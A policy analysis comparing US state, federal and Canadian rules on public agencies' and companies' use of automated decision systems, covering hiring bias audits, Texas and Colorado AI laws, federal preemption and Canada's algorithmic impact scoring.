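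Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. The employers included only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. They also showed that missing demographic data could change the results. In their example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's. If the tool also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would drop to 0.67.

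In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, the state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

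The 32 companies are probably among the more compliant. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city had not looked for companies that should have posted an audit and hadn't. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the state's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

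The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and examine audits more closely. But it refused to set up a process for finding violators on its own initiative, or to study why so few people complain. A system that relies on applicants' complaints will miss employers that ignore the duty to give notice.

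### Illinois, California and federal discrimination law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but Illinois and California added AI to their existing laws against employment discrimination. Those laws already covered public employers, so the new duties apply to them too.

*Illinois Public Act 103-0804* (2024) covers the state and every local government body, however few people they employ, and private employers with at least one employee in Illinois for twenty weeks of the year. Since 1 January 2026, employers have been liable if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and they may not use postcodes as a stand-in for characteristics such as race. They must also give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, as Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* explains, though the Act does not specify what the notice must contain.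 The state proposed rules on the notice's contents in May 2026 but withdrew them within weeks. The duty to give notice remained in force, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026).

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules on employment discrimination, issued regulations on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover state and local government as well as private employers with five or more staff. The regulations make clear that an employer can be liable for discrimination through software, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They do not require a bias audit, but a court can consider whether the employer tested the tool.

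California's privacy regulator adopted separate rules in 2025. By January 2027, businesses that let software make employment decisions with no real human involvement must notify people beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out. The rules implement a consumer privacy law that covers only larger for-profit businesses and companies that trade heavily in personal data, so a Californian bank may have to follow them, but a state agency using the same software does not.

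Federal discrimination law covers both kinds of employer. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It originally applied to private employers, and Congress extended it to federal, state and local government in 1972. Other statutes cover age and disability in both sectors. Title VII also prohibits practices with a disparate impact, unless the employer shows they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

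In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order does not repeal the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. But they must identify the practice that harmed them, which is difficult if nobody told them that software ranked their résumés.

### One résumé-ranking tool at an agency and a bank

Suppose a federal agency and a New York bank license the same ranking tool, and each receives 1,000 applications for a job. The tool gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100. At both employers, a recruiter reads the fifty highest-scoring résumés and ignores the rest.

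The other 950 applications went unread only because of their scores. By Kupor's own reasoning, the tool is high-impact because no official has reviewed the underlying record. The city's law applies to the bank because it covers screening at any stage, and the bank relies on the score alone to screen people out. If the recruiters read all 1,000 résumés and treat the score as a minor factor, both employers can probably avoid the stricter duties.

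| | Agency: high-impact | Agency: not high-impact | Bank: under the city's law | Bank: outside the city's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks on the tool** | Job-relatedness, accessibility and veterans' preference, plus testing before use, an impact assessment and monitoring | Job-relatedness, accessibility and veterans' preference | Yearly bias audit by an independent auditor | None specific to AI |
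| **Publication** | Entry in the use case inventory | Inventory entry and a summary of why the tool is not high-impact | Summary of the bias audit | None |
| **Notice to applicants about the tool** | None | None | At least ten business days before use | None |
| **Human review on appeal** | When appropriate | Existing ways to ask for reconsideration | None | None |
| **Penalty under the AI rule** | The agency must stop using the tool | None | Fines of up to $1,500 a day | None |

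When the stricter duties apply, the agency has more work to do internally, but the bank has to tell applicants and the public more. The agency doesn't have to hire an outside auditor, publish selection rates by race and sex, or tell applicants that software will rank them. The bank doesn't have to show under Local Law 144 that the tool picks good employees. With a large enough pool, a tool that scored people at random would tend to produce ratios close to 1 and so do very well in a bias audit. The agency should catch such a tool when testing it or when checking that the selection method relates to the job.

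Title VII applies in all four columns, but the procedures differ. An applicant rejected by the agency normally has 45 days to contact a counsellor there, and the agency investigates the complaint itself before an outside body hears the case. An applicant rejected by the bank has up to 300 days to go directly to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal body that enforces Title VII. An applicant can win punitive damages only from the bank, and only for intentional discrimination.

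New York State has also amended its human rights law. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a business necessity test similar to Title VII's. A low impact ratio on the bank's website would therefore help a rejected applicant, even though Local Law 144 attaches no consequence to it.

### Tools that only advise a human

Both sets of rules exclude tools that merely advise, but they differ on which tools count as advisory. The city's statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrow that phrase to three situations: the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of a covered tool.

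Suppose the bank gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each. The law applies, because the score counts for more than either of the others. If the bank cuts the score to 30% and raises the other two to 35%, the law no longer applies, although the score could still decide every close contest between candidates. Many employers don't use explicit weights, which makes the rule hard to apply. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

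Under Kupor's test, the score's weight alone does not determine whether a tool is high-impact. An agency could give the score 40% and still avoid the strict rules if an official had reviewed the whole application and could justify the result from it. But an agency that gave it 30% would have a high-impact tool if officials simply accepted the scores. Kupor's test is the better one because it concerns what officials do with the output, but it is harder to verify. An inspector would have to work out from the file whether an official had read 1,000 résumés or only certified that she had.

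The agency at least leaves a written decision and an inventory entry that others can inspect. A bank that decides the city's law does not cover its tool does not have to record that decision or tell anyone.

Illinois avoids the problem by requiring notice whenever an employer uses AI in an employment decision, even if the output has little influence. Employers cannot escape the requirement by having a human make the final decision. However, they may have to give notice of trivial uses, and applicants who see the same notice on every job advertisement may stop reading it.

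## US states: laws that bind agencies where company rules were dropped or delayed

Illinois and California gave public and private employers the same new duties. Texas lawmakers began with a bill aimed mainly at companies, but in 2025 they passed two laws whose most detailed duties apply to government.

### The first Texas bill

*H.B. No. 1709*, which state representative Giovanni Capriglione proposed in December 2024, set out duties for developers, distributors and deployers of "high-risk" AI and exempted small businesses. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a decision about, for example, a loan, a home, insurance or an essential government service. To count as a substantial factor, the system's output had to be likely to alter the outcome and weigh more than any other factor. This narrow test is close to the one in New York City's hiring law.

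Suppose a large landlord uses software to score prospective tenants and nearly always follows the score. Under HB 1709 the landlord would have had to:

- take reasonable care to protect tenants from foreseeable discrimination
- adopt a risk management policy before using the software
- write an impact assessment every year, and another within ninety days of a substantial change
- tell applicants who interact with the software what it is for, which factors it uses and how people and software share the decision
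- suspend the software if it broke the rules, and report any discrimination it caused to the state and to the people affected
- explain decisions, and hear appeals from people whose health, safety or fundamental rights a decision had harmed

The attorney general could have fined the landlord $50,000 to $100,000 for each violation it failed to fix within thirty days. But job applicants might have gained little from the bill. Although it listed employment among the decisions it covered, its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an employment context.

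HB 1709 was less clear about whether it covered state agencies. It defined a deployer as a person "doing business in this state", which doesn't obviously describe a benefits office or a parole board, although the bill's list of decisions included parole. Its clearest requirement for agencies was to report their use of AI to the state's IT department.

### What the enacted law kept

In March 2025 Capriglione filed a replacement bill. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) described it as removing many of the requirements on private developers, deployers and distributors. It became the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and keeps none of the landlord's six duties.

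| | HB 1709: companies | HB 149: companies | HB 149: government bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk policy and impact assessment** | Required for high-risk AI | None | None |
| **Telling people they are dealing with AI** | Required for high-risk AI | Health providers only | Required for any AI that interacts with consumers |
| **Explanation and appeal** | Required for seriously harmful decisions | None | None |
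| **Social scoring** | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| **Identifying people from biometric data or images gathered online** | Banned | An older consent law applies, with new exceptions for AI | Banned without consent, if it infringes a legal right |
| **Discrimination** | Reasonable care required | Banned if intended | Banned if intended |

Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them worse because of the rating. Under HB 149, a city housing office could not, for example, move a family down its waiting list because software had rated their social media posts as antisocial. HB 1709 would have applied the same ban to private landlords, but HB 149 does not.

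The ban on biometric identification mostly attaches a new penalty to conduct that was already unlawful, because a government body breaches it only if gathering the data would also infringe a right under the constitution or an existing law. The disclosure duty does add a new obligation, requiring agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, even if it is obvious.

### Proving intent

Suppose the landlord's software learned from past evictions and rejects Black applicants twice as often as white ones. Under HB 1709, the state could have asked whether the landlord had taken reasonable care, for instance by comparing rejection rates before relying on the scores. Under HB 149, the attorney general has to show that the landlord used the software "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and the difference in rejection rates is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

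If a landlord never checks its rejection rates, the attorney general has little evidence that it intended to discriminate. Under HB 149, a company cannot be held liable for a violation it discovers through its own testing. But a landlord with no discriminatory purpose has no violation to discover, so the law gives it little reason to test. Another ban, on AI that infringes constitutional rights, is even harder to enforce because it applies only where infringement was the "sole intent".

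These tests fit poorly with the reasons lawmakers gave. The Texas Legislature's analysis of HB 149 cites testimony that AI may "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make wrong decisions, but a law that requires intent does not cover inadvertent harm. Rejected tenants can still turn to the federal Fair Housing Act. In a 2015 case from Texas, the Supreme Court confirmed that the act covers practices with a discriminatory effect.

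Capriglione himself seems to have overestimated the law's reach. According to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, he said that an insurer whose AI wrongly refuses cover to 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each refusal. But HB 149 does not ban mistaken refusals, and its ban on discrimination exempts insurers that state insurance law already covers. The ban also treats federally insured banks as compliant if they follow banking law.

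Only the attorney general can enforce HB 149. A company has sixty days to fix a violation, after which a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000, or $80,000 to $200,000 if the violation cannot be fixed. The bans that apply to any "person" probably bind agencies too, because Texas law normally counts government bodies as persons. But to enforce them against a state agency, the attorney general would have to sue a body that the office usually represents in court.

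HB 149 also excuses state agencies, but not companies, from a duty in any year when the legislature has not set aside money for it. The agency only has to tell the state's budget board and estimate the cost. This exemption could cover the duty to disclose AI, though not the bans, and it does not extend to cities and counties.

### What Texas agencies have to do under SB 1964

Texas imposed on its own agencies several duties it had dropped for companies. *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since September 2025, requires state agencies to give the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's IT department, an inventory of their AI systems. The inventory must describe each system's purpose and what the agency does to reduce its risks.

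Further duties apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, decisions about a person's access to a government service. An output is a controlling factor if no human gives it meaningful consideration, or if it could change the outcome. Texas Policy Research's *SB 1964* describes these systems as tools that decide without meaningful human review, which omits the second part of the test. If a benefits officer reads every claim carefully but a high fraud score could change her decision, the score is a controlling factor, although a federal agency might well argue that it was not a principal basis.

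SB 1964, however, excludes systems intended for "a preparatory task", so an agency could argue that a fraud score is exempt because it only prepares a claim for an investigator. Because the law's test concerns access to government services, it also leaves out software that ranks applicants for state jobs or helps police identify suspects.

An agency that uses a heightened scrutiny system, or the system's vendor, must assess the risk of unlawful harm, the system's limitations and how it handles data. The agency must document security risks and performance before use and after any material change, and post a standard notice wherever the public interacts with the system. The impact assessments are confidential, so a claimant can learn from the notice that AI is involved but cannot see what the assessment found. SB 1964 also does not require DIR to publish the inventory, whereas federal agencies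 publish theirs.

Vendors face harsher consequences than agencies. A vendor that ignores two notices in a row, with about a month to respond to each, can lose its contract. A repeat offender can lose the right to sell to the state. The worst outcome for an agency is a court order to stop.

DIR's board adopted a code of ethics and minimum standards in February 2026. According to the University of Texas at El Paso's summary, *TAC219 General Information*, staff must be able to review a system's inputs and outputs, and to disable it if the results are harmful or inaccurate. Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reported in May that every agency had completed the 2026 review of its IT, which included questions about AI. Agencies do not have to send DIR their completed notices, so DIR will not routinely see whether the notices are accurate.

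The council that HB 149 created to study AI across both sectors has made less progress. Industry Insider reported in August 2026 that appointments to it were still pending. The council can train officials and write reports but cannot bind anyone, whereas the one proposed in Capriglione's earlier bill, HB 1709, would have had power to make rules.

### Why Texas changed course

Business groups opposed HB 1709 before Capriglione filed it. TCJL, a Texas group that speaks for business on lawsuits and liability, recorded that every business group commenting on his draft asked him to remove people's right to sue. He removed it but kept most of the rest of the draft. In January 2025, the Bloomberg Government opinion article *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* argued that the bill would raise costs for any Texas business that used AI.

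Some critics of the original bill supported its replacement. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market campaign group, thanked Capriglione for removing "onerous" provisions and praised "his narrowed focus on government use of the technology". The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House* welcomed regulatory certainty and protection from expensive lawsuits.

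Capriglione told IAPP that he had listened to industry and hadn't wanted to be "overburdensome". Restricting government, he said, "is actually easier to get done because it's a public process". This explains why agency rules pass, but doesn't show that agencies' AI is more dangerous. Senator Tan Parker, who sponsored SB 1964, came closer to making that case. In the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), he wrote that state and local governments increasingly use automated tools for decisions that affect individuals, and that existing law did not adequately address transparency and accountability. But landlords and lenders use such tools too, as Capriglione recognised in his first bill.

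Two law firms looked to national politics for an explanation. Goodwin (2025) wrote that Capriglione's proposal "went in for repairs" immediately after Republicans won the White House and Congress in November 2024. But Capriglione filed the strict version in late December, seven weeks after the election. Robert Brown of Latham & Watkins suggested to IAPP that lawmakers may have weakened the law to prevent a federal ban on state AI rules. The proposed ban reached Congress in May 2025, two months after the company duties were dropped. Pressure from business fits the dates better, though the change of president in January 2025 may have strengthened that pressure.

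### Agencies first in other states

Virginia is the clearest example of agencies being easier to regulate than companies. In January 2024, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered standards for state agencies' use of AI, which he could do on his own authority. In March 2025, he vetoed a bill on companies' high-risk AI, arguing that it would stifle the industry and that existing laws already protected consumers. That same month, Kentucky lawmakers sent their governor a bill on state government's use of AI, and it became law.

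Connecticut took more than three years to go from regulating state agencies' AI to regulating companies' AI. A June 2023 law required a public inventory of agencies' AI systems and ongoing checks for discrimination. It also barred agencies from adopting any system they determined would have an unlawful disparate impact. The state senate passed bills on companies' AI in 2024 and 2025, but both failed in the house. Governor Ned Lamont opposed them, partly because he did not want Connecticut to act alone.

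Connecticut has since passed the CART Act, which applies to companies. Its first duties took effect on 1 October 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). One requires employers giving formal notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. This helps workers and policymakers, but not someone who was denied a loan based on a model's output.

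New York's case suggests that even rules for agencies can be weakened. As passed in 2024, the LOADinG Act would have barred state agencies from using automated systems for decisions on benefits or rights without meaningful human review, and required an impact assessment every two years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, made in early 2025, left mainly disclosure of the tools that agencies use in employment decisions, an inventory of agencies' AI, and protections for state workers. For companies, the state's best-known AI law, the RAISE Act of December 2025, covers developers of the largest models rather than deployers.

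### Colorado's single law for both sectors

Colorado began by regulating developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems rather than its own agencies. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, required both groups to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Deployers also had to write annual impact assessments, notify people and offer appeals. The act covered decisions on jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education, legal services and essential government services.

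The legislature's staff at first thought the Act would hardly affect state agencies, because most of the state's systems for calculating benefits and checking eligibility followed rules written by people (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-008*, 2025). That changed as software firms added generative AI to products that agencies already used. By August 2025 the state's IT office was cataloguing these systems, assessing their risks and preparing them to comply with the Act, which also covers companies (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025).

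Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect, so neither government agencies nor companies ever had to comply with it. After failing to agree on amendments in 2025, lawmakers moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, then repealed the Act in May 2026. Its main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that the Act had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

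The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The landlord would no longer have to look for discrimination in advance but would still have to tell tenants about the software. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* still covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits and their renewal, which public bodies mostly make.

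SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it. xAI sued in April 2026 to block the original Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case might delay its replacement. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still treated 1 January as companies' compliance deadline.

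Companies are also asking for more time. The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Jordan Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. Companies will have little time to plan around the final rules, which will appear only shortly before the start date, but those in Colorado have known since May 2024 that some duties were coming.

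Colorado legislators also shelved three bills from 2026 that would have limited law enforcement's access to data that could identify people, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. One of the bills concerned the location histories that number-plate cameras collect.

### California's empty inventory

A law that binds only agencies can also have little effect. In 2023 California required its Department of Technology to inventory every high-risk automated system that state agencies used or planned to use. The law covers systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including those about employment, housing, health care and criminal justice. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies, and none reported any such system.

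In May 2025, reporters at CalMatters, a non-profit news site, named two systems that seemed to belong on the list. California's prison service uses one to score inmates on how likely they are to reoffend. The state's unemployment agency had used the other to score benefit claims for fraud, and around the end of 2020 the agency stopped payments on 1.1 million claims. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, later estimated that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

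The prison scores are the clearer omission because the law names criminal justice and covers tools that only assist a decision. The unemployment case dates from 2020, so whether that software belonged in a 2024 inventory depends on how the agency was still using it. The case does show how much harm such a system can do.

The department's chief technology officer told CalMatters that it relied on agencies to report accurately. Agencies have an incentive to report nothing, because reporting a high-risk system attracts questions from legislators and journalists, and reporting none probably won't. Federal agencies have a similar incentive, yet they reported hundreds of high-impact uses for 2025. Their inventories cover all their AI, so outsiders can at least see which uses they didn't classify as high-impact. California asked only for high-risk systems, so outsiders had nothing to check when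 an agency answered "none".

### The federal order on preemption

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, seeks to curb state AI laws. Only an act of Congress, or a federal regulation that Congress has authorised, can override state law, so the order works indirectly. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband grants from states that have them. It singled out Colorado's 2024 Act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

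The order also told two White House advisers to draft legislation overriding conflicting state laws. The draft was not to override lawful state rules on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure, or "state government procurement and use of AI". The White House's recommendations to Congress in March 2026 kept the exception for states' own use. If Congress followed them, Texas could keep SB 1964 and Connecticut could keep its agency inventory, while Colorado might lose its rules for landlords and lenders.

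The exception covers the proposed legislation but not the lawsuits. Still, the Justice Department would have a weak case against a state's internal rules. One of its main arguments is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court has long given states more freedom as buyers than as regulators.

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow, especially for start-ups, and that the most restrictive state can set policy for the whole country. They have some evidence for this. Zweifel-Keegan describes "vastly different thresholds" in the California and Colorado rules that start on the same day, so a lender in both states has to check its systems against each set of rules separately. The argument does not apply to state agencies, because a Texas benefits office never has to follow Colorado's rules. Supporters of preemption therefore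 give up almost nothing by exempting the rules states set for their own agencies.

Opponents, some of them Republicans, reply that Congress would be removing protection without replacing it. Capriglione told IAPP that Congress was a long way from passing anything that would sufficiently protect his constituents, and that the ban it was considering in 2025 would lead to "thousands of court cases". The loss of protection is the stronger argument against a bare ban on state laws, but it would be much weaker if Congress set federal duties for deployers at the same time.

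The threat can affect states even before Congress acts. When Governor Greg Abbott signed H.B. No. 149, he wrote that if federal law later prohibited state enforcement, he would instruct agencies to make sure Texas did not lose federal funding.

### Bills in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last category would have covered rules for deployers, such as Colorado's, and the House proposed no federal duties to replace them. Brown thought "no version" of Texas's HB 149 could have survived the ban. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed that December, shortly before the president issued his order.

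As of early December 2026, Congress had neither overridden the states' AI laws nor passed either of two 2025 bills that would create federal duties. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require large companies that deploy automated systems to assess the impact of decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit, and would let states keep their own laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them for federal testing, but would impose no duties on a landlord who scores tenants. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

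## Canada: a scoring system for departments and a failed bill for companies

Canada's federal government has had binding rules for its own automated decisions since April 2019. In June 2022 it introduced a bill to regulate companies' AI, but the bill died in January 2025 without a final vote.

A Canadian department answers a fixed questionnaire about an AI system, adds up the points and looks up which safeguards that score requires. US agencies instead have to judge whether a system is high-impact.

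### Which decisions the directive covers

The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, sets management rules for federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when software makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. An administrative decision affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, for example by refusing a permit or hiring someone for a public service job. About 97 institutions must comply, according to the Government of Canada's June 2025 *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

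The directive covers many systems that could escape the strict US rules. It includes software that only follows rules written by people, provided those rules stand in for someone's judgement. It also covers a score or summary that an officer sees when considering a case, even if the officer makes the final decision. Canadian departments therefore cannot use the principal-basis argument. If a department screens résumés with AI, the directive applies however carefully its recruiters read them. It also applies to a pilot as soon as the output affects real clients.

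The guide exempts simple calculations, such as a fee based on a published formula, and rules that need no interpretation, such as a minimum age of 18. It also exempts research, and systems that a department built or bought before April 2020 and has not significantly changed since. Departments can ask a government review board for further exemptions.

The exemptions for whole institutions probably matter more. The Canada Revenue Agency is outside the directive because of its founding statute, although it collects taxes and pays family benefits. The Canadian Armed Forces do not meet the legal definition of a department, though the civilian Department of National Defence does. National security systems are also exempt, but under the guide, departments should still follow every requirement that would not harm security.

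The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reviews its directive on automated decision-making every two years and has amended it several times. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments file signed compliance reports and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. It also proposed banning some uses, such as predicting crime from a person's profile alone, and ending the exemption for Agents of Parliament, such as the auditor general.

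The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have added a requirement for departments to record complaints and the cases in which staff overrode the software. It would also have removed the duty to release government-owned source code and the section on the consequences of non-compliance. The Secretariat amended the directive in June 2025, and its scope guide from that month does not list Agents of Parliament among the excluded bodies.

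### From answers to a level

A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts to design a system and again before launch. It then publishes the final version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in 2024. The risk questions include whether the algorithm can explain its output, whether it keeps learning while in use, and how easily the department could reverse a decision. Riskier answers carry more points, and the total is the raw score.

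The table below uses the example of a model that recommends whether to approve or refuse work permit applications. The last column is invented for illustration, and the other figures come from the tool.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Permit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project** | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| **System** | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| **Algorithm** | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| **Decision** | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| **Impact** | 20 | 52 | 28 |
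| **Data** | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| **Raw score** | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. They ask whom the department consulted, how it checks its data, whether it keeps an audit trail, how clients can challenge a decision and how it protects their privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points gets a 15% deduction:

current score = raw score × 0.85, if the mitigation score is at least 80% of 77

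current score = raw score, otherwise

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the department needs 62 points. If the department earns only 61, the permit model keeps its raw score of 92, which is 54.4% of the maximum of 169 and puts it at Level III. With 62 points, the model's score falls to 92 × 0.85 = 78.2, or 46.3% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II.

The next table combines the current score ranges with the main safeguards in the directive's April 2023 text. The 2026 tool still ties peer review and human involvement to the impact level.

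| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| **Expected impact** | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| **Peer review** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| **Notice** | None | Plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | The same, plus a published description of the system | As for Level III |
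| **Human involvement** | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| **Approval to operate** | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

For a permit applicant, the most important difference between Levels II and III is that the directive requires an official to make the final decision only at Level III. At Level II it lets software refuse the application, though immigration law may still require an official to decide. One extra mitigation point, by moving a system from Level III to Level II, can therefore remove both the directive's guarantee of a human decision and the requirement that the department's most senior official approve the system.

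The peer review requirement stays the same, but it is looser than the independent audit that New York City's hiring law requires. Reviewers can be academics, government experts, non-profit researchers or contractors the department pays. A department can also publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of commissioning a review.

Rewarding departments for reducing risk makes sense, but the deduction is a crude way to do it. A department that scores 61 points gets no deduction, while one that scores 62 gets the same deduction as one that scores 77. Some of the points are also for things the directive already requires, such as giving clients a way to challenge decisions. However, the riskiest systems stay at Level IV even with the deduction, since a system with the maximum raw score would still be at 85%. The deduction moves a system from Level III to Level II only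 if its raw score is between about 87 and 99, and from Level IV to Level III only if it is between about 129 and 149.

The tool's rule that departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer is harder to defend. The rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it lets a department lower its score by not knowing the answer. If the permit office could not answer questions on which its model should have scored ten points, the raw score would fall from 92 to 82, and the model would be at Level II without any deduction.

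Many systems score far from these boundaries. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance system, completed on an earlier version of the tool, gives the system a raw score of 30 and places it at Level I. The system identifies claims that recalculation would not change, so that staff can concentrate on the others. Officers still recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. At Level I, the department did not have to obtain a peer review or give notice.

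### Adding different risks together

Because the tool adds up all the risk points, a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. A system with the worst possible answers on both impact and the type of decision would score 60 points (52 + 8), or 36% of the maximum. It would need at least 26 or 27 more points from the other areas to be rated as having more than a moderate impact.

The extreme case is unlikely, because a system that dangerous would probably score points elsewhere too. But the same thing can happen near a boundary between levels. If the permit model used less personal data and scored 20 for data instead of 31, its raw score would be 81 and it would drop to Level II. Using less data reduces the risk to privacy, but an applicant who is wrongly refused loses the same job either way. M-25-21 does not have this problem, since a significant effect in any one of its six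 areas makes a system high-impact.

There is still a good case for a common form. Officials in every department answer the same questions, without having to decide what "principal" means, and they learn at the design stage which safeguards to budget for. Because departments publish their answers, a journalist or a rejected applicant can dispute a particular one. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* identifies as a weakness that departments assess themselves, and publication gives some protection against this.

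The Secretariat could keep these advantages and limit how far departments can trade one risk against another by setting a minimum level. For example, it could place any system that scores more than half of the impact points at Level III or above, regardless of the other answers. The permit model, with 28 out of 52 points, would then stay at Level III however well the department protected its data.

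### Few published assessments

In April 2024 the public register of impact assessments had 18 entries, while a research database listed 303 uses of AI by federal agencies and other public bodies, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues compiled the database from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests.

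The two figures measure different things, so the 303 uses can't be read as a count of missing assessments. The Logic gives two examples from Redden's database: a Public Health Agency pilot that looked for signs of suicide in certain "hot spots", and software the Canada Revenue Agency used to analyse the tone of its internal audit reports. Neither appears to have been used to make decisions about individual clients, and the revenue agency is exempt anyway.

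In November 2025, the federal government published an inventory of its AI use cases, which it calls a register. The register excludes low-risk features of commercial products, such as spell checkers (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems from 42 institutions, of which 39% were in production and 44% still in development.

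They also found that departments use 86% of the systems internally. Internal use does not exempt a system from the directive. For instance, the employment department has a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers assessing employers' requests to hire foreign workers. Only staff use it, but it could influence whether an employer gets permission.

The shortfall in assessments is probably much smaller than a comparison of 18 with 409 suggests. Das and colleagues found that 21.4% of the systems, or about 88, use personal information. If 39% of those are in production, as in the register overall, about 34 systems in use handle personal information. The relevant number could be lower, because some of these systems won't make or support decisions about clients and some will predate April 2020. It could also be higher, because almost a quarter of the entries don't specify their data.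 Departments may well have added assessments since April 2024.

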